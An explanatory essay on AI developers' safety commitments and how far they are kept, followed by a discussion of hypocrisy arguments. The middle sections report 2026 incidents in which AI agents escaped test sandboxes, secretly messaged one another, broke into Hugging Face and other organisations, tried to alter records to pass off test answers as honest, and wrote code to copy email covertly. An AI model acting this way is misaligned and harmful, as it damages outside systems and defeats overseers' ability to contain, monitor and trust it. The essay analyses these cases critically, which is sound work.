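In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included promises to have testers attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish what their models can and can't do. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and created no way to check whether companies kept them.

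In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every question separately, agreed 76% of the time, and settled their disagreements with their co-authors.

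The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%.

These scores measure what companies showed the public, which may be more or less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, so a company could keep a promise in private and score zero. This probably matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored nothing, because a company has good reason not to describe its locks. (The results section of the study gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores.)

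Other scores look generous. The average score for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images received the points automatically. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues also can't tell which of these steps the companies would have taken without promising to.

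The answers to individual questions are more informative than the averages. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to attract customers. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. OpenAI missed five points, including one for reporting its model's limitations. A few months later, after the flattery update, it promised to announce known limitations along with its updates. Keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence that a company will keep one that does, for the same reason that success at an easy task is weak evidence of success at a hard one.

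### Grades from a campaigning organisation

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, publishes grades for AI developers twice a year. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven volunteer experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators of responsible conduct, using public documents and a survey that the companies could choose to answer. They gave letter grades from A (4 points) to F (0 points). They judged whether each company's practices were good enough, not whether it had done what it said.

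| Developer | White House commitments met, end of 2024 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |

A company can keep most of its promises and still get a C if it promised too little. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Marks were lowest for existential safety, which covers plans to prevent a catastrophe that threatens humanity's survival. OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+ in that category, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six developers got an F.

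eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. There are other reasons for caution. The institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and low grades help that campaign. The reviewers may also be strict. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asking for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. No developer comes anywhere near proving that.

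Stricter grading lowers developers' grades more than it changes their ranking, and both scorecards put the same three developers at the top. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both scorecards reward openness. Wang and colleagues counted only published evidence, and the Index has a category for sharing information.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four developers with the highest grades, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the industry's voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place. Only companies that had made such a pledge could weaken or drop it, so the finding partly reflects which companies made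 one.

### Twenty percent of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to look for ways to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to this work. Computing power is scarce and expensive because training and testing large models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both leaders resigned. Fortune (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team, who said OpenAI had never kept the pledge. They said managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, although its total use never came close to 20%. Tech Brew later summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Leike did not mention a percentage when he resigned, but Fortune (2024) quotes him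 as saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

It is harder than it should be to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise. According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources said OpenAI never clarified whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI also described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety work, not specifically to the superalignment team.

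These readings differ widely. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. Safety research would get 20 units every year on the most generous reading, but only 5 units a year, spread across every safety team in the company, on the least generous. If OpenAI's total capacity then grew to 300 units, 5 units would be less than 2% of it. The New Yorker's figure could therefore be accurate even if OpenAI had kept its promise on the least generous reading.

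But hardly anyone who heard "20%" in 2023 would have expected 2%. Either OpenAI meant the narrow reading and its announcement was misleading, or it meant the broad one and broke its promise. The main evidence against OpenAI comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have left unhappy, but their accounts are consistent with each other and with Leike's public complaint. OpenAI could answer them by publishing what it allocated.

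OpenAI had the chips, so this case raises doubts about its willingness to keep its word rather than its ability. It therefore gives more reason to doubt OpenAI's future promises than a flattering chatbot does. The pledge was also so vague that either 2% or 20% would have satisfied it, which made it almost useless for predicting what the company would do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a similar document. The policy defined capability levels in advance, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, and required stricter safeguards at each one. As quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready.

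Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such promise. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the levels had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that they are low-risk, but passing those tests doesn't show that they are high-risk either. Laboratory trials might settle the matter, but more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. It cited a report in which RAND, an American research institute, calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

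Competition was another reason. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would no longer be able to do useful safety research. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report a further reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a new level, because admitting it could force the company to pause.

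Anthropic withdrew the promise before having to act on it, so it didn't break the promise in the ordinary sense. The promise was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A footnote in the second version let it lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, who already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, say the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

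Anthropic did keep other promises from the same policy. In May 2025 it introduced its third level of safeguards, including filters that block requests related to chemical and biological weapons, and these remain in force. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and 11 companies had done so by early 2026. Anthropic says that it could introduce the safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It has a good record on cheap and moderately expensive promises, but it gave up the pause, which would have been far more expensive.

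Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but changed their minds. They reason that dropping the promise and explaining why was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and using the footnote to get out of it. This is a fair defence of what Anthropic did in 2026, but it doesn't make the original promise any more reliable. Anthropic writes that it knew from the start that it probably couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone, and had hoped that governments would be coordinating by then, so a reader in 2023 who trusted the promise to pause was also relying on governments to coordinate.

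Anthropic's new promises will be easier to keep. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it describes as public but not binding. The old policy set a high level of future safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't match it. The new policy sets a lower level, which Anthropic will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, a model would reach the next threshold for automating AI research when it could do all the work of a junior researcher. Now it must compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic judges most of this itself, and outsiders review the risk reports only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic had put three further versions of the policy into effect by the end of May 2026, so the current one is best read as a statement of what the company intends now.

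Anthropic announced its change and argued for it, whereas the public learned about OpenAI's computing power from people who spoke to reporters. This difference is important for judging honesty, but it doesn't matter to anyone who had been counting on either promise.

### The sandboxes that leaked

Developers test whether a model can do dangerous things by letting it try in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should keep the model's actions from affecting the outside world. They rely on a factual claim, usually unstated, that the sandbox will contain the model. In 2026 several developers found that their sandboxes had failed to do so.

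There had been warnings, including a report published in May by METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. The report was based on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it documented 44 incidents in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some had escaped from sandboxes, while others had invented results or tried to hide what they had done. All the major developers, including Google, had such cases, and all four companies had helped make them public.

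The largest failure came two months later, when agents that OpenAI was testing on very difficult computer-security problems broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training found ways to message one another and reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed.

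OpenAI missed several chances to stop it. One of its teams noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents' activity crashed an internal system on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know that the agents had been using it to communicate. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were sending messages and reaching the internet again.

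Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own programs on 41 servers and downloaded private code. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An alarm at OpenAI on 19 July led it to evidence that its own agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

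OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a day after making the connection. It had taken eight days from the start of the break-in to notice anything wrong, and eight weeks had passed since an agent first reached the internet without permission. The slow detection reflects poorly on OpenAI's competence. Its quick announcement is evidence of honesty, but weaker evidence because the victim had already gone public. OpenAI (2026) also gave the announcement a flattering headline, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation".

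OpenAI then let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine the agents' records in its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

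Later accounts also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. METR found that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. It found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could pass off those answers as honestly obtained, and that they tried to alter the records of what they had done. OpenAI also said in its August account that most of the agents already had the answers.

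The OpenAI agents, like the Anthropic models Greenblatt had complained about in April, were trying to get credit for work they hadn't done, but they were far more capable and persistent. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their restrictions, which may have encouraged the behaviour. Training that rewards a model for appearing to succeed could well have caused both failures. If so, the easy failure was a warning of the serious one, although a single case can't show how often that happens.

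OpenAI's critics doubted that outsiders had seen enough. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, limited it to one week of a two-month episode, and gave the outside researchers six days in its offices. They had so much to read that they used AI models to help, and METR's chief scientist called those models "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which fell outside the permitted week, was probably more important. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except what the report noted, and praised the company for setting a precedent. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with developers.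 Their findings strongly support OpenAI's account of the week they investigated, but the rest of its account still depends on OpenAI's word.

Anthropic's failure was different. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Anthropic had found the cases itself, but slowly, as the earliest of the tests dated from April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). According to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, some of that summer's incidents happened because a wrongly set up test had left a route to the internet open, while the models' instructions described everything as a simulation.

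OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier, while Anthropic's tests were missing one. That makes the behaviour of Anthropic's models less alarming, since they were acting on false information about where they were. But Anthropic itself looks more careless than OpenAI, because checking that a test computer is offline is much easier than containing hundreds of cooperating agents. Axios reported that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

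OpenAI promised in 2025 to block launches over behavioural faults, and by late August 2026 it was delaying the release of its Astra model while it re-examined its safety practices. The delay was expensive and in keeping with the promise, which makes the promise look more credible. However, OpenAI was facing a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and a great deal of bad press at the time, so releasing the model on schedule would have hurt the company too.

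### How disclosure changes a record

All these incidents are public because someone chose to report them, and a developer that reports its failures looks worse than one that hides them. The number the public hears about depends on three things:

reported failures = failures × share noticed × share published

Suppose a developer has 20 escapes in a year, notices 80% of them and publishes every one it notices. The public learns of 16. Another developer has 60 escapes, notices half and publishes a tenth of those, so the public learns of 3. Anyone who ranks the two by reported escapes will put more trust in the second developer, which had three times as many. If customers and politicians rank them that way too, the first developer will learn to publish less.

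A lack of bad news from a secretive developer is weak evidence that its models are under control. In the 2026 Safety Index, Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-. DeepSeek and Mistral each received a D-, so it would mean little if neither ever reported an escape.

Disclosing a failure is also evidence that a developer is open. If an open developer would publish an escape 90% of the time and a secretive one 30% of the time, publication triples the odds that the developer is open. But if the victim has already announced the break-in, even a secretive developer might admit to it 80% of the time, since somebody would probably identify the developer anyway. An admission then raises the odds by only about an eighth. OpenAI's admission in July is closer to the second case. Anthropic's came nine days later, when admitting to something similar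 was probably less embarrassing than it would have been in June.

OpenAI has since made a disclosure that seems to have been less forced. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November 2026 OpenAI described an event from a few weeks before, in which an agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and no email left the system. With no victim to complain, OpenAI might have been able to keep the event to itself. But California had sued the company two days earlier, which gave it a strong reason to look open.

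The suit suggests that the public had heard about only a fraction of OpenAI's incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Губайловский adds that, according to the prosecutors, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, and that most of these cases had never become public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. It says it investigated the Hugging Face break-in thoroughly and published its findings, and that all large developers face the same risks.

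These are an opponent's allegations in court, and no judge has tested them yet. If they are accurate, OpenAI was open with the people affected, which a company trying to hide its failures would avoid. But the public would still have been judging its record from a small and unrepresentative sample of incidents, those too big to keep quiet and those OpenAI chose to describe.

OpenAI's argument that its competitors face the same risks is reasonable, and better data could test it. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of these may prove trivial, and the total doesn't give a failure rate for either company without the number of test runs. Reporting incidents is also still voluntary in the United States. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, said this was why he couldn't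 be sure that the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented.

Until developers have to report failures on the same terms, the failures that outsiders discover are a better basis for comparing developers, because they don't depend on a developer's willingness to publish. This evidence is also biased, since outsiders are more likely to notice a break-in that does damage. Hugging Face noticed 41 compromised servers, but it could not have known about the message that one agent left for another in May.

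## Does a speaker's inconsistency weaken the argument?

Critics of AI companies often cite a dropped pledge or a careless launch as a reason to dismiss what those companies say about danger. People who warn about AI and people who dismiss the warnings face similar complaints when their actions don't match their words.

A speaker can be inconsistent in at least four ways: by making two statements that can't both be true, by acting against their own words, by breaking a promise, or by changing their mind. Most of these don't make the speaker's argument any better or worse.

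### Contradictions, broken promises and changes of mind

Suppose a developer tells customers that its agents have never left their sandboxes, but tells a regulator that exactly two have. At least one of these statements is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. If a listener had given each statement an independent 80% chance of being true, they should now give each 44%, with an 11% chance that both are false (for example, because five agents escaped). Other evidence may favour one of the statements. In this case, the statement to the regulator is more believable, because a company has little reason to invent escapes.

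A contradiction weakens an argument when one of the conflicting statements undermines a premise. A developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it behaved well in tests, but say elsewhere that the model usually recognises tests and behaves better in them. If the second statement is true, the test results are poor evidence of safety. A listener can see this without judging the developer's character. If the developer had contradicted itself about the date of the tests, the argument would be unaffected, though the listener would have a reason to check the developer's other facts.

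Breaking a promise doesn't make a speaker's factual claims false. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is a good reason to rely less on its next promise, but it doesn't make Anthropic's reasons for thinking that more capable models could be dangerous any weaker or stronger.

Someone who changes their mind has also made two statements that can't both be true, but no longer asserts the first. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, imagines an atheist whose friend tells him that he can't really believe what he says because he used to be an altar boy. The friend would have a point if the man had served at the altar last Sunday. If he last served 30 years ago, he has probably changed his mind, and as a child he may not have had much choice.

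Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, is a well-known example of an AI researcher who changed his mind. When he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He explained that GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any one person with far fewer connections than a human brain, so he suspected that it had a better way of learning. Anyone can examine that reasoning, and the timing fits his explanation, since GPT-4 had come out two months earlier. Hinton's earlier mistake is a reason to treat his new estimates with caution, but not to doubt that he believes them.

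Audiences can still hold a change of mind against a speaker. Pillow, Hale and colleagues (2023), in *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy*, cite research on leaders who changed their minds about a moral position. People thought them more hypocritical than leaders who had never treated the matter as a moral one, unless a personally transformative experience explained the change. Hinton revised a factual estimate, so new evidence should be enough to explain his change.

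### "You smoke too"

When a speaker's conduct contradicts their words, critics often respond with a tu quoque (Latin for "you too"). Aikin's main example is a father who tells his son not to smoke because it is unhealthy and addictive. The son replies that his father smokes and has no right to lecture him. This doesn't refute the father's claim, because cigarettes are just as harmful whatever he does.

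Aikin thinks the son may be making a better argument. If the father regularly smokes, perhaps he doesn't believe his own advice, and nobody should accept advice on the authority of someone who doesn't believe it. This is a conclusion about the father's authority, so it matters only if the son was relying on his father's word.

The charge also has to fit the facts. A father who sends a small child to bed at 7:30 and stays up himself isn't applying a double standard, because children need more sleep. A vegetarian who gives in once and eats ribs is weak-willed, but probably sincere. Aikin therefore accepts the charge only if the speaker regularly acts against the advice, in similar circumstances and at about the time of giving it.

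He also argues that hypocrisy can cast doubt on a speaker's arguments as well as on the speaker's word. If the case for doing something is as strong as the speaker claims, it is fair to ask why the speaker doesn't do it. A listener who isn't an expert may suspect that the speaker chose convenient evidence or ignored standard objections, which is a good reason to look for what is missing. But if the listener looks and finds nothing, or hears the same argument from someone who lives by it, the first speaker's hypocrisy no longer matters to the argument.

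Conduct can also be evidence that a proposal is impractical. Aikin quotes the conservative writer Peter Schweizer, who asks how liberal prescriptions can work for everyone else if they don't work for the liberals who recommend them. The question is reasonable if those liberals have the means to follow their own advice and would benefit from doing so alone. But some proposals work only if many people act together. In Aikin's example, the passengers on a train could overpower a robber if they all rushed him, but he would shoot anyone who tried it alone. A passenger who urges everyone to rush the robber but stays seated when nobody else moves isn't a hypocrite.

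Al Gore's critics pointed out that he campaigned against global warming while travelling by plane. Aikin replies that if even Gore, with his money and motivation, can't avoid flying, that supports his complaint that governments and industry have done too little to provide alternatives. Aikin calls this reply "tu quoque judo", because it uses the force of the accusation against the accuser. Likewise, a father's failure to give up cigarettes is good evidence that they are addictive. But the reply works only if the speaker's own argument predicts the failure, so a father who could stop whenever he liked, and smoked because he enjoyed it, couldn't use it.

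### Losing the right to blame

The son complained that his father had no right to lecture him, but he didn't object to what his father said about cigarettes. Philosophers would say the father had lost the standing to blame, which a person can lose while being completely right.

Philosophers often explain the objection to hypocritical blame by pointing to a double standard. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* gives the example of a politician who condemns people for breaking Covid-19 restrictions and then breaks them for his own benefit. He holds others to a stricter standard than himself, so they resent his blame. But his hypocrisy doesn't change whether breaking the restrictions put people at risk.

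People may also object to hypocrisy because doing so helps keep moral talk honest. Schaefer and Jeffers used game theory to model how people send true and false moral signals, according to University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025). One of them says that knowing this purpose helps people tell when someone is misusing the objection for political ends.

Suppose the head of one AI company accuses a rival of releasing a model without proper tests, and the rival points out that the accuser did the same last year. The rival may be right to complain of hypocrisy, but the public wants to know whether the rival's release was reckless. The rival hasn't answered that, because both releases may have been reckless.

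A tu quoque ("you do it too") is more useful as a question than as an argument. In *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, Lumer (2011) summarizes the traditional view that it is a legitimate request for someone to make their positions consistent, but not a good argument. If a father who smokes tells his son not to, the son would learn more by asking his father why he still smokes.

### When conduct is evidence

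What people do is evidence of what they believe, but its strength varies enormously. It depends on how much less likely a sincere believer would be to act that way than an insincere one:

likelihood ratio = P(conduct | speaker believes the claim) / P(conduct | speaker doesn't believe it)

Suppose a woman says a bridge is about to collapse but drives across it every day, although there is another bridge nearby. Perhaps 2% of people who believed the warning would do that, compared with 90% of people who didn't. Her conduct is 45 times as likely if she doesn't believe her own warning, so a listener who initially gave an 80% chance that she believed it should lower that to about 8%.

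Suppose a man says that flying damages the climate but still flies to conferences. Perhaps 60% of people who believed this would fly anyway, compared with 90% of those who didn't, so the same listener's confidence in his sincerity should fall only from 80% to 73%. His behavior is weaker evidence of insincerity than the woman's because he would have to give up part of his career with hardly any effect on the climate, while she could avoid a danger to herself by taking another road.

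The speaker's sincerity is also a separate question from whether the claim is true. If a passer-by who knows nothing about engineering doesn't believe their own warning about the bridge, the warning is worthless, but their disbelief is no evidence that the bridge is safe. If the engineer who inspected the bridge gives the warning but still drives across every day, her driving suggests that she thinks it is safe, and her opinion is evidence that it is. An expert who acts against her own warning can therefore weaken the claim in a way that a layperson can't. But if she has published photographs of the cracks, other engineers can judge the bridge for themselves, and whether she drives across it matters much less.

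### Executives who build what they fear

The best-known charge of inconsistency in AI is against executives who warn of catastrophe and build the technology anyway. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, makes this charge and quotes the heads of three companies. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. Musk called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation.

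The page compares these warnings with limits others have set. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, decided he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. NASA allows at most a 1-in-270 chance that a launch will kill its crew. The bottom of Amodei's range is about 27 times NASA's limit and 33,000 times Compton's. The comparison is rough, because Amodei's figure includes catastrophes that would leave many people alive.

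Some people conclude from this behaviour that the executives don't believe their own warnings and are using them as advertising. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is real and the companies are unfit to handle it, and they consider Amodei's estimate much too low. Only the first conclusion weakens the warning. A driver who says his brakes are failing but keeps driving may be telling the truth, and his passengers should worry more because he hasn't stopped.

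The executives' main reply, which Anthropic gave when it dropped its promise to pause, is that less careful companies would take the lead if a careful one stopped. This resembles the reply of Aikin's train passenger. Consistency depends on how much the company's choice changes the danger, not on the total danger. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the company keeps building and 22% if it stops. Continuing is then consistent with great fear. If the executive thinks stopping would reduce the chance to 15%, continuing is much harder to justify.

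Compton could have made the same excuse, but he decided it would be better to risk the Nazis getting the bomb first than to accept even a tiny chance of burning the atmosphere. A Nazi bomb would have been a lesser disaster than the one he feared, whereas an AI executive may expect a rival to cause the same disaster. The executive therefore has a better excuse than Compton would have had, provided the rival would build the same thing at least as dangerously.

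It is hard to check whether a company is more careful than its rivals, and each company has a commercial interest in believing that it is. They can't all be right, so some of the companies that use this defence to justify building AI must be wrong about themselves, though they could still be sincere.

An executive who warns that AI is dangerous but keeps building it gives listeners some reason to doubt that the warning is sincere. If a listener starts out 80% confident that the executive is sincere, and 40% of executives who believed in the danger would keep building, compared with all of those who didn't, that confidence should fall to 62%. But a listener who based the starting estimate on how sincere heads of AI companies typically are has already counted this evidence. Every head of an AI company builds AI, and anyone who left the business out of fear is no longer in that group.

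An executive's conduct is more informative when it differs from that of other executives. Aikin's passenger can refuse to rush the robber alone, but he looks insincere if he stays seated when everyone else gets up. Likewise, an executive who says that only competition prevents a pause should support enforceable rules that would bind every company. Opposing every such rule would be hard to explain if the warning and the excuse were both sincere.

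### People who warn but live normally

Critics make a similar complaint about people outside the companies. They argue that anyone who really believed AI might kill everyone would take desperate measures, perhaps even violent ones, so people who don't take such measures can't really believe it.

People who warn of an AI disaster rarely resort to violence, but this is very weak evidence that they doubt their own warnings. Someone can think a disaster is likely and still think violence is wrong. Even someone with no moral objection would have to believe that violence would work, and there is little reason to think so. Attacking a few executives or data centres would probably change which company built dangerous AI first, not whether any company did, and the backlash would discredit everyone who had given a warning. Almost nobody resorts to violence, whatever they believe about AI. If 99.9%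 of believers and 99.99% of non-believers refrain from it, a person's peaceful behaviour is practically no evidence of what they think.

The argument is also unfair as a test of sincerity, because the only way to pass it is to do something terrible.

Milder versions of this objection deserve more attention. A critic might ask why someone who fears extinction still pays into a pension. The answer depends on the odds that person has given. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% still thinks there is an 80% chance of needing the pension. It would be much harder to believe someone who claimed to be 95% sure that everyone would be dead within ten years but gave up holidays to save for a retirement 30 years away.

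Sacrifices that fit a warning are evidence of sincerity for the same reason. Hinton gave up his job at Google, and said he did so to speak freely. He was 75 and well known, so leaving was a smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for a young researcher with a mortgage. His departure is still evidence that he believes the danger is real, but whether he is right depends on his reasons and on how good his judgement is.

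### Incompetent and dangerous

Some sceptics call AI systems incompetent and overrated, but also say that they are dangerous. Critics accuse these sceptics of contradicting themselves, arguing that a machine can't be both useless and a menace.

Many things are dangerous because they work badly, such as a car with poor brakes or a chatbot that encourages a person with an eating disorder to go hungry. The chatbot can do harm without being clever if the user trusts it. A sceptic can therefore consistently think that AI is too limited to overthrow humanity but sounds confident enough to mislead patients, and that overselling its abilities makes this worse.

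A sceptic may be able to explain even a more direct apparent contradiction. "AI can't do office work" and "AI will cost office workers their jobs" could both be true if employers believed the advertising and dismissed their staff before finding out that the AI couldn't do the work. The sceptic would contradict themselves only by adding that employers never dismiss anyone until the replacement works.

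People who warn about superintelligence face the reverse complaint, that they fear a machine that can't count the letters in a word. But they usually expect the danger to come from a later machine, not the one that fails today. Before calling either side inconsistent, a listener should ask what that side thinks the system does badly and whom they think it endangers.

### How hypocrisy affects an audience

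Experiments on the credibility of climate researchers give some idea of how much a speaker's conduct affects listeners. In 2016 Attari, Krantz and Weber used two large online surveys to test whether Americans would take advice on saving energy from a researcher who used a lot of it. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) reports their conclusion that researchers, including themselves, should reduce their own carbon footprints.

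Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) repeated and extended their earlier work with 3,646 people in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*. Each participant read about a talk by a leading climate researcher with more than 150 publications. He advised the audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport, and he recommended one government policy, such as a carbon tax. Someone then asked about his own home. Half the participants read that it was modest, with a low energy bill, and the other half read that it was large, with a high energy bill.

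Sparkman and Attari (2020), in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, analysed answers from 2,204 people who read about a woman, either a scientist or a neighbour, recommending a renewable energy plan. Her own lifestyle was unsustainable, somewhat sustainable or highly sustainable. The table shows how much lower ratings were when the speaker's conduct contradicted the advice. For the 2020 experiment, it compares the unsustainable speaker with the somewhat sustainable one.

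| Experiment | What participants rated | Drop in average rating | Drop as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Credibility, −1 to +1 | 0.55 | 28% |
| 2019 | Credibility, −1 to +1 | 0.44 | 22% |
| 2019 | Support for the policy, 1 to 5 | about 0.2 for most policies | 5% |
| 2020 | Credibility, −1 to +1 | 0.33 | 17% |
| 2020 | Interest in the energy plan, 1 to 5 | 0.33 | 8% |

Hypocrisy reduced the speaker's credibility much more than it reduced people's willingness to follow the advice. In the 2019 experiment, it had no statistically significant effect on support for renewable energy, the most popular policy.

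Even the effect on credibility partly reflects how credibility was measured. One of the six statements in the 2019 scale was that the researcher's behaviour matched his advice, and participants who had just read that it didn't would naturally disagree. That statement could account for up to 0.33 of the 0.44-point drop, if everyone moved from one end of its scale to the other. At least 0.11 points must have come from the other five statements, which covered things like his sincerity, his authority on climate science and the quality of his advice.

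None of these figures measures belief in the claim. Sparkman and Attari asked participants whether they thought the woman's information was true, but combined the answer with six others into one credibility score. The experiments therefore don't show that people stop believing in global warming when they learn about a researcher's energy bill. They also rely on what people said they would do after reading a fictional story.

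Interest in the energy plan was 0.51 points lower when the scientist lived unsustainably, but only 0.18 points lower when the neighbour did. Participants may have reasoned, as they would about the bridge engineer, that someone who understands the danger and doesn't act on it can't think it very urgent. They may also expect more of experts. Speakers with highly sustainable lives were no more credible than those with somewhat sustainable ones, so a perfect life wasn't necessary.

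Reform also helped researchers' credibility. In a second experiment, with 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues described researchers who used to fly a lot or waste energy at home. Participants found those who had cut back about as credible as the researchers with low footprints in the 2016 study. They judged them by their current behavior, as Aikin recommends for the former altar boy.

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and three co-workers at Yale argue that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of bad behaviour falsely signals that they behave well. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the team's five studies. In the first, 619 people read four stories about misconduct, such as an athlete taking drugs or a student cheating in an exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned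 the misconduct, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved.

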